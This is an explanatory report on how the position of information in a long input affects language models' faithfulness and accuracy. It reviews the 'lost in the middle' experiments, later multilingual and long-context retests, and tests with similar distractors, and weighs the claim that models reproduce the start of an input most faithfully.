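# Position effects on factual consistency in language models

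## What faithfulness means and how a model reads its input

A position effect is a change in a language model's output caused only by where a piece of information appears in the input. For example, a model summarizing a contract may report a date correctly when the sentence containing it is in the opening paragraph, but misstate or omit the date when the same sentence is on page forty. Such effects matter to anyone who relies on a model's output for a long text without rereading the original.

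One claim about position effects is that language models reproduce information from the start of the input most faithfully. This matters in practice because software developers could respond by splitting long sources into short pieces, so that every passage is near the start of an input. Whether the claim holds depends on what "faithfully" means and on how a model reads text.

### Tokens, the context window and attention

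Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in the standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, define a language model as a system that predicts the next word from the words before it. The model assigns a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. To write, it picks a token, adds it to the text and predicts again. In English, most tokens are roughly words, but the 12-word German title of Einstein's paper on mass and energy makes 27 tokens.

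The context window is the largest amount of text, counted in tokens, that a model can take in at once. Early models of the present type often had windows of 512 to 2,048 tokens (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2024, *Lost in the Middle*). Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, has a window of a million tokens, according to Artificial Analysis' page on the model. That is about 2,500 pages, based on Anthropic's estimate of about 500 pages for 200,000 tokens (*How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?*).

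Inside the model, each token starts as a list of numbers, a vector, and passes through a stack of layers that revise it. Information moves from one token to another through a step that engineers call attention. In the 2025 draft of the same textbook, Jurafsky and Martin reduce attention to a weighted sum:

aᵢ = Σ αᵢⱼ xⱼ, summed over all j ≤ i

Here xⱼ is the vector of the token at position j, αᵢⱼ is the weight it receives when the model works on position i, and aᵢ is the result. To compute the weights, the model scores how well each earlier token matches the current one, then converts the scores into positive numbers that add up to one. With three candidate tokens and scores of 2, 1 and 0, the weights are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If a fourth token also scores 2, the first token's weight falls to 0.40, although its score is unchanged. Real models use the same principle, but they run many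 such comparisons in parallel in every layer and use separately learned versions of each vector for comparing and summing.

The condition j ≤ i in the formula means that a token can attend only to itself and to the tokens before it. The software enforces this by setting the score of every later token to minus infinity, which becomes a weight of zero. GPT, Claude and Llama all work in this left-to-right way, as Jurafsky and Martin explain in their chapter on large language models. Every later token can attend to the first token, but the model processes the first token without any information about what follows. The last token can attend to the whole input, but only the output comes after it. If a user pastes in a document and types a question underneath, the question's tokens can attend to the document, but the document's tokens cannot attend to the question. Each end of the input therefore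 has some advantage, and the rule alone does not determine which end has the greater one.

A weighted sum also stays the same when its vectors are reordered along with their weights, so models need a separate signal for position. This signal is either an extra vector for each slot in the sequence or an adjustment inside attention that depends on the distance between two tokens.

### Faithfulness, coverage, truth and accuracy

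Faithfulness, or factual consistency, is agreement between an output and the source that the model received. An invented museum notice shows how it differs from its neighbours:

> The Ellsby town museum opens an exhibition on Marie Curie on 3 May. It shows eleven letters that Curie wrote in Paris. Entry is free on Sundays.

Suppose the notice is accurate, and four models summarise it.

| Output | Faithful? | Facts from the notice, of three | True? |
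|---|---|---|---|
| A. The Ellsby museum's Marie Curie exhibition opens on 3 May, with eleven of Curie's letters from Paris and free entry on Sundays. | Yes | 3 | Yes |
| B. The Ellsby museum's Marie Curie exhibition opens on 3 May, with eleven of Curie's letters from Paris. | Yes | 2 | Yes |
| C. The Ellsby museum's Marie Curie exhibition opens on 5 May, with eleven of Curie's letters from Paris and free entry on Sundays. | No | 2 | No |
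| D. The Ellsby museum's exhibition on Marie Curie, winner of two Nobel Prizes, opens on 3 May, with eleven of Curie's letters from Paris and free entry on Sundays. | No | 3 | Yes |

Output B is faithful but has lower coverage, which is the share of a source's content that appears in the output. Output D correctly states that Curie won two Nobel Prizes, but the notice does not mention this, so the source does not support the claim. In *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022), a contradiction of the source, as in C, is an intrinsic hallucination, and content that cannot be verified from the source, as in D, is an extrinsic one.

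*The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026) expresses the difference between C and D as two rules, both applied to the separate claims in an answer. Under the faithfulness rule, the answer fails unless the reference text supports every claim. Under the factual-correctness rule, it fails only if a claim contradicts the reference, or is specific and false. The rules give the same verdict on A, B and C and opposite verdicts on D. The researchers also had people label 900 question-and-answer pairs for factual correctness, then had seven models judge the same pairs. For most combinations of judge and answering model, agreement with the human labels improved when the judge's instructions described correctness instead of faithfulness.

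The word "hallucination" blurs faithfulness and factual accuracy. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) traces how its meaning spread from text not grounded in the input to text that is wrong about the world. "Faithfulness" is the safer term for questions about sources, though it has odd consequences. If the Ellsby notice had said the museum owned eleven letters when it really owned twelve, a summary that repeated the error would be faithful but false, and correcting the number would make the summary unfaithful.

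*On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) reports how often summaries are faithful to their source and how often they are unfaithful but true. Three annotators read one-sentence summaries of 500 BBC articles and marked every span that the article did not support. The best of the four systems, all far weaker than current models, produced faithful summaries 26.9% of the time, or 34.7% when summaries that were unfaithful but true were also counted. The journalists' own summaries were faithful less often, at 23.1%. They were the introductory sentences of the articles, and they often held true details that the rest of the text did not repeat.

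Faithfulness on its own is also easy to satisfy. Maynez and colleagues point out that a document always supports its own first sentence, so a system that copies only that sentence would get a perfect score, and models would appear to be most faithful to the start. Coverage can also make a faithful summary look unfaithful. In *On Positional Bias of Faithfulness for Long-form Summarization*, Wan, Vig and colleagues (2024) imagine five documents with no overlap and a five-sentence summary, with each sentence perfectly faithful to a different document. The whole summary looks only 20% faithful when checked against any one document, because the other four sentences concern something else. Wan, Vig and colleagues instead check each sentence against all five documents and keep its best score, which gives the summary full marks.

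Many position experiments measure answer accuracy rather than faithfulness, usually by a simple rule. Liu and colleagues, for example, count an answer as correct if it contains any of the accepted answers. Asked when the Ellsby exhibition opens, a model could reply "3 May, with forty letters on show" and pass, whether or not the notice supports the detail about the letters. It could also pass without using the notice at all. In the tests by Liu and colleagues, GPT-3.5-Turbo, a 2023 model from OpenAI, answered 56.1% of the questions correctly with no documents and 88.3% when it received only the document that held the answer. More than half of its correct answers may therefore not have depended on the document. Conversely, if the input also held last year's notice, with an opening date of 12 April, a model that answered "12 April" would be repeating its input accurately but getting the question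 wrong.

### Position in the input, position in the output

Primacy is an advantage for information at the start of the input, and recency is an advantage for information at the end. In "Lost in the Middle", Liu and colleagues found both, with worse performance on information in between. Lead bias is a tendency to draw a summary's content from the opening of the source. If nine of the ten sentences in a summary of a long report come from its first page, the summary shows lead bias even if all nine are wrong. Primacy in faithfulness would mean that the facts a summary takes from the first page are correct more often than those it takes from page thirty. The literature does not keep these terms separate. Wan and colleagues, for instance, use "lead bias" to mean better performance when the important documents come first.

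Position in the output is separate from position in the source. The last sentence of a summary may report the source's first paragraph. But when a summary follows the order of its source, its last sentences also cover the source's last pages, so a rise in errors there could come from either position. Earlier errors may also affect later sentences, because a model predicts each new token from text that includes what it has already written. A wrong date in the second sentence of a summary is part of the input for the third. Outputs can be long enough for this to matter. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1*, a documentation page from September 2026, lists that model's maximum output as 128,000 tokens, or about 320 pages at the company's conversion rate.

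One can also measure position in the input either in tokens from the start or as a share of the total length. Liu and colleagues used passages of at most 100 tokens, so in a test with 20 passages the tenth began no more than about 900 tokens in, near the middle. In a million-token input, the same 900 tokens lie within the first thousandth. The share taken up by "the first document" varies too. In the scientific articles that Wan and colleagues split into five sections, the first section averages about 1,200 words, a fifth of the input. In their largest test set, with 100 documents per input, the first document averages about 900 words, a hundredth of the input.

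### The claim and its premises

The claim under test is that models reproduce information at the start of the input most faithfully, and that splitting a long source into short pieces therefore makes the output more faithful. The claim holds only if four things are true, and evidence for one is often not evidence for the next.

1. Position matters. Moving a piece of information, with everything else held constant, has to change the output. The way to check is a position sweep, which places the same information at several points in the input and compares the results. Liu and colleagues did this by reordering documents, which leaves the correct answer as it was. A comparison of the first and last pages of ordinary documents cannot do the same job, because those pages differ in content as well as in place.

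2. The effect is not an artefact of selection or measurement. Writers often put their plainest and most important statements first, and a model that copies those statements nearly word for word will make few mistakes with them wherever they stand. The measuring instrument can also be at fault. Most large studies use a faithfulness judge, a model that decides whether a source supports a statement, and Wan and colleagues found that such a judge's verdicts shift when the documents change order.

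3. The start beats the end as well as the middle. A curve that is high at both ends shows that the middle is a bad place, and it gives no reason to prefer the opening to the close. If the end does equally well, a user could put the crucial passage last, next to the question, and lose nothing.

4. Splitting the source removes the problem. This can fail even if the other three hold, because every piece has a beginning, a middle and an end of its own. If faithfulness drops after a certain number of tokens, pieces shorter than that number escape the drop. If it drops in the middle share of any input, whatever the length, splitting only multiplies the middles. Someone or something must also join the partial results, and when a model does the joining, its input is a new text in which some pieces come first and others come later.

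## Finding one fact among many documents

The best-known evidence for the first of the four premises, that position changes the output at all, is an experiment on models from 2023. Liu and colleagues posted it as a preprint that July and published it in 2024. Most later work on position repeats their design or responds to it. The task is a simple lookup in which the model has to use the one passage in the input that contains the answer.

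### The 2023 experiment

Liu and colleagues started with 2,655 questions that people had typed into Google, each with an answer that human annotators had found in a Wikipedia paragraph. For each question they assembled 10, 20 or 30 short Wikipedia passages and put the question after them. One passage, the gold document, contained the answer. The others were difficult distractors, the passages that a search system ranked as most relevant to the question among those that did not contain the answer. The researchers then ran a position sweep, moving only the gold document. The inputs were small by later standards, about 2,900 tokens for 20 passages.

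The table gives the percentage of correct answers with 20 passages. GPT-3.5-Turbo and Anthropic's Claude-1.3 were commercial models, and the other two were open. The second column is the score with no documents, and the last is the score with only the gold document.

| Model | No documents | Gold 1st | 5th | 10th | 15th | 20th | Gold alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 56.1 | 75.8 | 57.2 | 53.8 | 55.4 | 63.2 | 88.3 |
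| Claude-1.3 | 48.3 | 59.9 | 55.9 | 56.8 | 57.2 | 60.1 | 76.1 |
| MPT-30B-Instruct | 31.5 | 53.7 | 51.8 | 52.2 | 52.7 | 56.3 | 81.9 |
| LongChat-13B (16K) | 35.0 | 68.6 | 57.4 | 55.3 | 52.5 | 55.0 | 83.4 |

GPT-3.5-Turbo has the accuracy curve that most people associate with "lost in the middle". Its accuracy differed by 22 points between its best and worst positions, and when the gold document was tenth or fifteenth, it answered fewer questions correctly than with no documents. With 30 documents, a version with a longer context window scored below its no-document baseline at all five interior positions tested, including 50.5% at one of them.

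Oddly, a model can do worse with the answer in its prompt than without it. The distractors are probably part of the reason, since they are on the right topic and full of plausible but wrong names and dates. The instruction to use only the search results may also have contributed, because a model that followed it and missed the gold document could not fall back on what it had learned in training.

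None of the other three models fell below its baseline in this test. Performance also varied much less with position for Claude-1.3 and MPT-30B-Instruct, with 4.2 and 4.5 points between their best and worst positions. The drop of more than 20 points that later papers often cite came from one model, and the next largest was 16.1 points, for LongChat-13B.

Accuracy seems to depend on the number of passages after the gold document as well as the number before it. GPT-3.5-Turbo scored 62.4% when the gold document was last of 10 passages and 53.8% when it was tenth of 20. Its longer-window version scored 50.5% when the gold document was tenth of 30. Longer lists also contain more distractors, so these comparisons don't isolate the effect of position. Still, the results are evidence against the idea that accuracy simply falls with distance from the start.

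Liu and colleagues tested whether the U-shaped curve persisted under several changes to the experiment. Using random Wikipedia passages as distractors raised every model's accuracy, but accuracy still depended on position. GPT-4, tested on a sample of 500 questions, scored higher than the other models but also showed a U-shape. In the main experiment, the distractors ran from most to least relevant, as search results do, so a model might have learned from its training data to favour the top of such a list. When the researchers shuffled the distractors and said so in the prompt, the U-shape remained, but scores fell slightly with the gold document first and rose slightly with it in the middle or at the end. A little of the start's advantage therefore seems to come from the usual order of search results.

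Model size also affected the shape of the curve. Among Meta's Llama-2 models, the versions with 13 and 70 billion parameters (the learned numbers that make up a model) did well when the fact was near the beginning or end of the input, while the 7-billion version mostly did better near the end. *lost in the middle replicates*, a LessWrong forum post, reran the 10-passage test on a compressed copy of that smallest model. The dip in the middle reappeared, though the poster thought the curve looked more like a Nike swoosh than a U.

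### Copying a string from a list

Question answering mixes several abilities, so Liu and colleagues added a test that requires almost only copying. In key-value retrieval, the input is a list of pairs of random 128-bit identifiers. The model receives the first identifier of one pair, the key, and must return the second, the value. Because the identifiers are random, a model cannot answer without using the input, and no distractor is closer in meaning than another. The test is also closer to measuring faithfulness than question answering is, because a correct answer must reproduce a string from the input exactly.

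Claude-1.3 was almost perfect with lists of 75, 140 and 300 key-value pairs, the longest of which was about 15,000 tokens. It could copy a value from anywhere in an input much longer than those used for the questions, so its small dip on the questions probably did not come from an inability to retrieve text from the middle. GPT-3.5-Turbo and MPT-30B-Instruct did worst when the correct pair was in the middle, and the lowest score in the test was 45.6%. With 140 pairs and the correct one at the start, LongChat-13B tended to write code for looking up the key instead of giving the value.

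### The same design on newer models

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, repeated the question-answering design in October 2026 with eight models and 500 questions in each of four languages. The smallest model was Alibaba's Qwen3-1.7B, with 1.7 billion parameters, and the largest included DeepSeek-V4, with 1.6 trillion, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2. Each input held 20 documents, with the gold document at position 0, 4, 9, 14 or 19, the same positions as in the table above. The next table gives the gap in percentage points between each model's best and worst positions, with reasoning mode off.

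| Model | English | Chinese | Arabic | Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 6.8 | 8.5 | 6.7 | 9.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.5 | 4.5 | 2.3 | 6.2 |
| Qwen3-30B | 2.3 | 3.0 | 4.3 | 5.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | 2.8 | 2.0 | 4.5 | 3.8 |
| Qwen3-235B | 2.3 | 3.8 | 5.5 | 1.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 2.1 | 3.8 | 6.3 | 3.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 2.7 | 3.7 | 6.2 | 3.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.1 | 2.7 | 1.2 | 2.7 |

By the same measure, GPT-3.5-Turbo's gap was 22 points, about ten times that of GPT-5.2 in English. The English gap halves between 1.7 and 8 billion parameters and hardly changes from 30 billion upwards. The remaining gap is close to the noise. A gap of 2.1 points is about ten questions out of 500, and because the measure subtracts the score at the worst position from the score at the best, it comes out above zero even if a few answers change at random. The shape of the curves is better evidence that a real position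 effect remains. Li and colleagues report that most models still did better with the gold document at either end than in the middle.

Gaps were often wider outside English. The average gap across the eight models was 3.1 points in English, 4.0 in Chinese and 4.6 in both Arabic and Spanish. DeepSeek-V4's gap in Arabic was more than twice its gap in English, but GPT-5.2's gap was narrowest in Arabic. Larger models did not always have narrower gaps. In Arabic, Qwen3-235B had a wider gap than Qwen3-8B.

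Better models may not be the only cause of the fall from 22 points to 2, for two reasons. First, the retest was easier. Li and colleagues drew the 19 distractors at random from the MLQA question set, whereas Liu and colleagues had used the passages that a search system ranked highest. A harder multilingual version is possible. *Multilingual Needle in a Haystack* (2024) also took its questions from MLQA, but used a retrieval model to pick distractors relevant to each question. Random distractors did not remove the position effect in 2023, so they are unlikely to explain the whole fall, but they may well have made the effect smaller.

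The other reason is that a model may answer from memory. The retest has no condition without documents, so it can't show how many of the questions a model could have answered without them. If GPT-5.2 can answer most of the MLQA questions from memory, its curve will be flat wherever the gold document is, which would reveal little about how it uses the documents.

Li and colleagues tested reasoning mode, in which the model writes out a long chain of thought before answering, on DeepSeek-V3.2 and DeepSeek-V4. It flattened the curves further for both. To find out why, they examined the 65 questions that DeepSeek-V3.2 answered correctly at more of the five positions with reasoning than without. In 38.4% of these cases, the model without reasoning had failed to reconcile conflicting documents. In 27.7%, it had cited supporting documents but left out the most relevant one. The remaining 33.9% had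 no visible cause. This suggests that reasoning helps mainly with comparing and choosing between passages the model has already found. However, the sample is small and excludes any questions on which reasoning made the answers worse. Reasoning also takes more computation and time, which could rule it out for systems that must respond immediately.

### Inputs near the limit

Twenty short passages fill very little of a modern context window, so a curve that is flat at that length might not stay flat for longer inputs. In November 2025, Max McKinnon, a researcher at Google, tested the company's Gemini 2.5 Flash on a far longer input (McKinnon, 2025, *Retrieval Quality at Context Limit*). The input was the script of the television series *Friends* with 20 invented snippets of dialogue spread evenly through it, including one at the start and one at the end. In one snippet, Monica tells Phoebe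 that her favourite ice cream is honey lavender. The model received 26 questions about the snippets, all at once and with reasoning mode off.

The model answered all 26 questions correctly at each of seven lengths, the longest of which was about 647,000 words, or 92% of its input limit. It could not have answered from memory because the facts were invented, and McKinnon checked that the script contained no other correct answers to the questions. However, the test was too easy to show whether the model had a small advantage with facts near the start or end, because it answered every question correctly. McKinnon also notes that the script contained no competing or contradictory facts, so it had nothing like the distractors Liu and colleagues used.

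Other models of the same period did not all do as well. Ebrahimzadeh and Salili (2026), in *Not All Needles Are Found*, inserted invented facts into Balzac's *La Comédie humaine* at ten depths and ten input lengths, up to each model's maximum. When asked to repeat a stated fact, Gemini 2.5 Flash was right 98.4% of the time overall and DeepSeek-V3.2 99.4%, and both were almost perfect at every depth. GPT-5-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, dropped to about 80% when the facts were halfway through the text. Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's small model at the time, was right 78.7% of the time overall and 68.0% when the input filled its context window. Its accuracy also had the most pronounced U-shape of the four, with the deepest dip on questions that required an inference from the facts.

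The advertised window size was therefore a poor guide to accuracy. DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash both stayed close to perfect, though they had the shortest and longest windows of the four models, at 128,000 and a million tokens. The two models in between did not. These tests used a single planted fact, and several kinds of harder task produce failures that no longer appear in this one.

### More documents behind the first one

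*Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models* (Ghaffari, Fatehi and colleagues, September 2026) separates the effect of the gold document's position from the effect of how much text follows it. The researchers gave 40 of the original questions from Liu and colleagues to Gemma-3-4B-IT, a small open model from Google. With 20 documents, the model answered 52.5% of the questions correctly when the gold document came first and 32.5% to 40.0% at the other four positions. When the researchers kept the gold document first and changed only the number of distractors, accuracy stayed about the same, at 55.0% with 10 documents, 52.5% with 20 and 55.0% with 30.

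For this model, moving the answer away from the front lowered accuracy more than tripling the length of the list behind it did. But the sample had only 40 questions, each worth 2.5 points, so the test could easily miss a modest decline. The much larger samples of Liu and colleagues do show one. With the gold document first, the accuracy of the longer-window GPT-3.5-Turbo fell from 76.9% with 10 documents to 73.4% with 30, and that of MPT-30B-Instruct fell from 60.2% to 51.6%. The first position offers some protection from a long input, and how much depends on the model. None of these lists is longer than about 5,000 tokens, so these results do not show what happens when hundreds of thousands of tokens follow the opening passage.

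### Whether the start beats the end

Even among the 2023 models, not all did better with the gold document first than last. With 20 passages, GPT-3.5-Turbo scored 12.6 points higher with the gold document first, and LongChat-13B scored 13.6 points higher. MPT-30B-Instruct and Claude-1.3 scored higher with it last, by 2.6 points and 0.2 points respectively. Claude-1.3's difference amounts to about five questions in 2,655.

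Later studies disagree. The strongest recent evidence that models do best when the gold passage comes first is *Lost at the End*, by Liu, Gu and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one behind the 2023 experiment. They tested open models that read both images and text on questions about a picture, with up to 20 retrieved passages. With ten passages, the three main models scored 16 to 26 points higher with the gold passage first than last, on both question sets. In five of the six combinations of model and question set, accuracy did not recover at the end, even with 20 passages. Removing the image did not shrink the gap. A larger model, with 32 billion parameters, had a gap of 10.5 points, still far more than the 2.8 points between the best and worst positions of Qwen3-32B in the English retest. The two studies used different models, questions and distractors. *Lost at the End* used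 the wrong passages that a strong search system had ranked highest, which is a reason to doubt that the retest's small gaps would hold in a real search application.

Evidence that models do better with facts near the end is about as easy to find. *HELMET* (2024), a set of tests with inputs of up to 128,000 tokens, placed a fact at six evenly spaced depths and found that models generally did best when it was near the end. On long inputs the middle often beat the start, contrary to the claim, although a few models, such as Llama-3, still favoured the start. In *Do RAG Systems Suffer From Positional Bias?* (Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues, 2025), Qwen 2.5 7B answered 80.8% of questions correctly when the relevant passage was first of five and 82.7% when it was last, with the other passages only weakly distracting. A related model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, was among those in *Lost at the End* that did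 much better with the start. The favoured position can therefore differ even within one family of models, depending on the version and the test.

Two results from tasks other than lookup also suggest that position matters. *MGAL* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark built from United Nations reports of 8,000 to 128,000 tokens, in which 12 models had to choose the sentence that filled a gap. Errors were most common when the gap came early in the text, but gaps at different positions called for different sentences, so the test did not isolate the effect of position. In the October 2026 retest, Li and colleagues also ran a multiple-choice test in which they moved the correct option through positions (A) to (D). The models generally did best when it came first, whereas with documents the same models did best when the correct one was at either end.

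For simple lookup in English, a large recent model with reasoning mode off loses perhaps two or three points when the answer moves from its best position to its worst, and some models lose nothing measurable on planted facts. Position still has a clear effect in small models, in some mid-sized commercial ones, and wherever the distractors are convincing. These results don't support a general rule that models find facts more reliably at the start than at the end. A developer who relies on a small model would need to test it with the answer at different positions among realistic distractors to find out which end it favours.

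## Long inputs, similar distractors and reasoning tasks

The target's position can affect accuracy far more than it does in simple lookup when the input is close to the model's length limit, the surrounding text resembles the target, or the question and answer share few words. In some of these tests, accuracy differs by more than 80 points between positions.

### Inputs that fill the context window

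Many position tests leave most of the context window empty. In *Positional Biases Shift as Inputs Approach Context Window Limits*, Veseli, Chibane and colleagues (2025) gave six open models inputs that filled 6%, 12%, 25%, 38%, 50%, 75% and 100% of each model's context window. Llama-3-70B and Gemma-2-27B have windows of 8,000 tokens, Mistral-Small-24B and Qwen-2.5-32B have 32,000, and Llama-3.1-70B and Llama-3.3-70B have 128,000. A 25% input is therefore 2,000 tokens for Llama-3-70B and 32,000 for Llama-3.1-70B.

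The researchers put a short passage at the beginning, middle or end of irrelevant text and asked two yes-or-no questions about it. One passage states that Julie is younger than Julian and that Samantha is younger than Julie. The retrieval question asks whether Julie is younger than Julian, which the passage states directly. The reasoning question asks whether Samantha is younger than Julian, which requires combining the two facts. There were 400 such passages across four kinds of problem, all about invented people, so models could not answer from memory.

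With A for accuracy, the two advantages are differences from the middle:

primacy = A(first) − A(middle)

recency = A(last) − A(middle)

If primacy and recency are both positive, the curve is U-shaped and their sum measures its depth. Otherwise the depth counts as zero. Suppose a model scores 90% at the start, 70% in the middle and 95% at the end. Primacy is 20 points, recency is 25, and the depth is 45. If the score at the start falls to 65%, primacy becomes −5 and the depth drops to zero, although the model has only got worse. A study can therefore find no "lost in the middle" effect in a model that is still very sensitive to position.

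Veseli and colleagues found that, averaged over models and tasks, the U-shaped position effect was strong while the input filled up to half the context window. It was strongest when the window was about 38% full for retrieval and 25% full for reasoning. Beyond half, the advantage of the start over the middle fell steeply, and for retrieval the start was already worse than the middle at the halfway mark. The advantage of the end grew until the input filled half the window and then levelled off. When the window was full, Llama-3-70B reasoned best about passages at the end, next best about those in the middle and worst about those at the start. The other models shifted the same way, some less strongly, as did the results of a more realistic test in which the models had to find obscure facts in one Wikipedia page among several.

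When a source fills the window, these models are least reliable on its opening, which is the opposite of the claim under test. This may not carry over to newer models with much larger windows. Gemini 2.5 Flash made no mistakes on the *Friends* script even near its input limit, though that was an easier task. The largest window that Veseli and colleagues tested held 128,000 tokens, so the turning point for a million-token model may not be at 500,000. Tests at full length are also expensive. The researchers put the cost of running their whole set on GPT-4 Turbo at about $10,000.

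The results also complicate the case for splitting long sources. Cutting a source that fills the window into four pieces would restore the advantage of the start, but each piece would fill 25% of the window, close to the length at which the U-shaped curve was deepest.

### Finding the facts and combining them

Reasoning accuracy in the same study was about 10 points below retrieval accuracy, and its curves had much the same shape. Position could be harming the model's ability to find the facts, its ability to combine them, or both. To separate these effects, the researchers sorted the reasoning answers by whether the model had answered the paired retrieval question correctly.

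| Model | Reasoning correct when retrieval failed | Reasoning correct when retrieval succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 42% | 76% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 35% | 74% |
| Llama-3-70B | 52% | 76% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 39% | 72% |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 38% | 82% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 50% | 79% |

The models did no better than guessing (about 50%), and often worse, when they had missed the underlying fact. When they had found it, position mattered much less, and the curves for Mistral-Small-24B and Llama-3.3-70B were nearly flat. Most of the position effect in reasoning therefore seems to come from retrieval.

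The evidence is a correlation, and some passages may have been easier for both questions. Veseli and colleagues think this is unlikely because passages of the same kind follow one template. Lucky guesses on the yes-or-no retrieval questions count as successes, so the gap between the two columns is probably larger than it looks.

### Questions that share few words with the answer

In a typical planted-fact test, the question repeats words from the fact, so a model asked for Monica's favourite ice cream can find the answer by matching "Monica", "favourite" and "ice cream". *NOLIMA* (Modarressi, Deilamsalehy and colleagues, 2025) removes this overlap. In one item, a long text mentions that a character lives next to the Semper Opera House, and the question asks which character has been to Dresden. Answering requires the knowledge that the opera house is in Dresden. A harder version asks about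 the state of Saxony, which adds the step of linking Dresden to Saxony.

All 13 models had windows of at least 128,000 tokens and did well on short texts, but at 32,000 tokens most scored less than half of what they had on short texts. GPT-4o, one of the strongest at the time, fell from about 98% at 1,000 tokens to about 70% at 32,000. The models handled long texts much better when the questions were changed to share words with the fact, so length alone did not explain the drop. Adding a distractor that contained the question's keyword but was irrelevant to the answer also lowered accuracy.

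Modarressi and colleagues also tested Llama 3.3 70B with the relevant fact at different positions in the text. In long texts, accuracy on one-step questions dipped when the fact was in the middle, as in the 2023 experiment. Accuracy on two-step questions fell at every position, including the beginning and end. Putting a fact first or last helps only if the model can also connect it to the question.

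Real questions often don't use the source's wording. Someone who asks whether a lease has any penalties may need a sentence saying that the tenant forfeits the deposit. Position tests based on word matching probably understate how much accuracy on such questions depends on where the answer appears. Most of the flat curves for recent models come from these tests.

### A problem hidden among similar problems

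The most striking result in *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) is an 88-point drop on school mathematics problems. In the paper's Context Rot Evaluation, a model has to solve one word problem surrounded by filler, which is distractor text added to bring the input to 8,000, 32,000 or 64,000 tokens. The researchers put the problem either in the middle or at the very end, just before the model's answer. The results show how much worse the middle can be than the end, but not whether the start is better than either, because the researchers never put the problem there.

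The filler was either other maths problems with worked solutions, maths problems without solutions, or unrelated prose from Wikipedia and the news. The table gives the percentage of problems solved at 64,000 tokens, out of 50 problems per figure. DeepSeek-V3.2 received slightly less filler, about 60,000 tokens. The last four models are newer releases from the same companies as the earlier ones, and the researchers did not test them with prose filler.

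| Model | Worked solutions: end | Middle | Unanswered problems: end | Middle | Prose: end | Middle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5-7B | 94 | 0 | 92 | 4 | 90 | 58 |
| MiMo-v2-Flash | 96 | 8 | 98 | 4 | 98 | 100 |
| GLM-4.7-FlashX | 90 | 56 | 82 | 34 | 86 | 72 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, reasoning mode | 98 | 98 | 98 | 76 | 98 | 96 |
| Kimi k2.5 | 98 | 92 | 96 | 60 | 98 | 96 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 100 | 68 | 84 | 30 | – | – |
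| GLM-5.1 | 96 | 98 | 100 | 50 | – | – |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 100 | 96 | 100 | 82 | – | – |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 94 | 96 | 98 | 64 | – | – |

When the filler was worked solutions, MiMo-v2-Flash, a model from Xiaomi, solved 96% of the problems at the end of a 64,000-token input and 8% of those in the middle. The same model lost nothing in the middle when the filler was prose, so neither the length of the input nor the position of the problem was enough to cause the failure. With worked solutions, the loss grew with length, from 12 points at 8,000 tokens to 24 at 32,000 and 88 at 64,000. Those inputs would fill about 6%, 25% and 50% of a 128,000-token window, the range in which Veseli and colleagues found a deep dip in the middle.

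Newer models handled the worked solutions much better. At 64,000 tokens, GLM-5.1, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-K2.6 scored within 4 points of their end-position accuracy, though MiMo-V2.5-Pro still lost 32. All four did badly with unanswered problems, losing between 16 points (DeepSeek-V4-Pro at 32,000 tokens) and 56 (MiMo-V2.5-Pro at 8,000) across the three lengths. These losses did not consistently grow with input length, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro's largest, 32 points, was at the shortest length.

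Reasoning mode did not prevent these failures. It was on for three of the newer models and off for GLM-5.1, and their losses overlapped. DeepSeek-V4 had a nearly flat curve in the October 2026 retest of simple lookup in English, so a flat curve among random passages poorly predicts how the same family of models performs among near-identical problems.

Each score is based on only 50 problems, so the margin of error is about 14 points either way for scores near 50%, and the small differences in the table mean little. When the researchers repeated the DeepSeek-V3.2 test among unanswered problems with a different random sample, its score in the middle was 90% instead of 76%. The largest effects remained, with MiMo-v2-Flash scoring 12% instead of 8% in the middle of worked solutions.

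A second test used multiple-choice science questions, at 8,000 tokens only. All nine models scored 6 to 40 points lower when the target was in the middle of worked solutions, but only the 40-point drop, for Qwen 2.5-7B, was clearly more than chance. Similar filler could also lower scores when the target was at the end. With unanswered questions as filler, three models scored 28 to 46 points lower than with no filler.

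### Answers to the wrong question

Zhang and colleagues checked whether the wrong answers matched the correct answers to problems in the filler. For the five older models, 76% of wrong answers matched when the target problem was in the middle and 22% when it was at the end. Some matches are coincidences, because answers to school maths problems are often small whole numbers, and coincidence probably accounts for most of the 22%. The higher share in the middle suggests that the models were often solving a different problem or copying its solution.

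Qwen 2.5-7B is the clearest example. With 8,000 tokens of worked solutions as filler, every wrong answer it gave to a problem in the middle matched the answer to the last filler problem. When the filler problems were unanswered, 57% of its errors matched some filler answer, but only 5% matched the last one. The pattern is less clear for GLM-4.7-FlashX. In the middle of 64,000 tokens of worked solutions, 55% of its errors matched a filler answer, compared with 98% for Qwen and MiMo-v2-Flash.

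The researchers also gave the models the target problem twice, once in the middle of the input and once at the end. At 8,000 tokens, all nine models scored within 4 points of their end-position accuracy. At 64,000 tokens, the researchers repeated the test on the four older models that had lost accuracy when the problem was placed among worked solutions. MiMo-v2-Flash and Kimi k2.5 still recovered fully or almost fully, while Qwen 2.5-7B and GLM-4.7-FlashX remained 10 and 12 points below their end-position accuracy.

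That recovery mainly confirms that the model can solve the problem when it comes last, since an input with a copy at the end already contains the easier version of the task. Putting both copies in the middle better tests whether repetition itself helps, and the results were mixed. Among unanswered problems, Kimi k2.5 rose from 40% to 92% and MiMo-v2-Flash from 22% to 70%, but Qwen 2.5-7B stayed at 4% among worked solutions.

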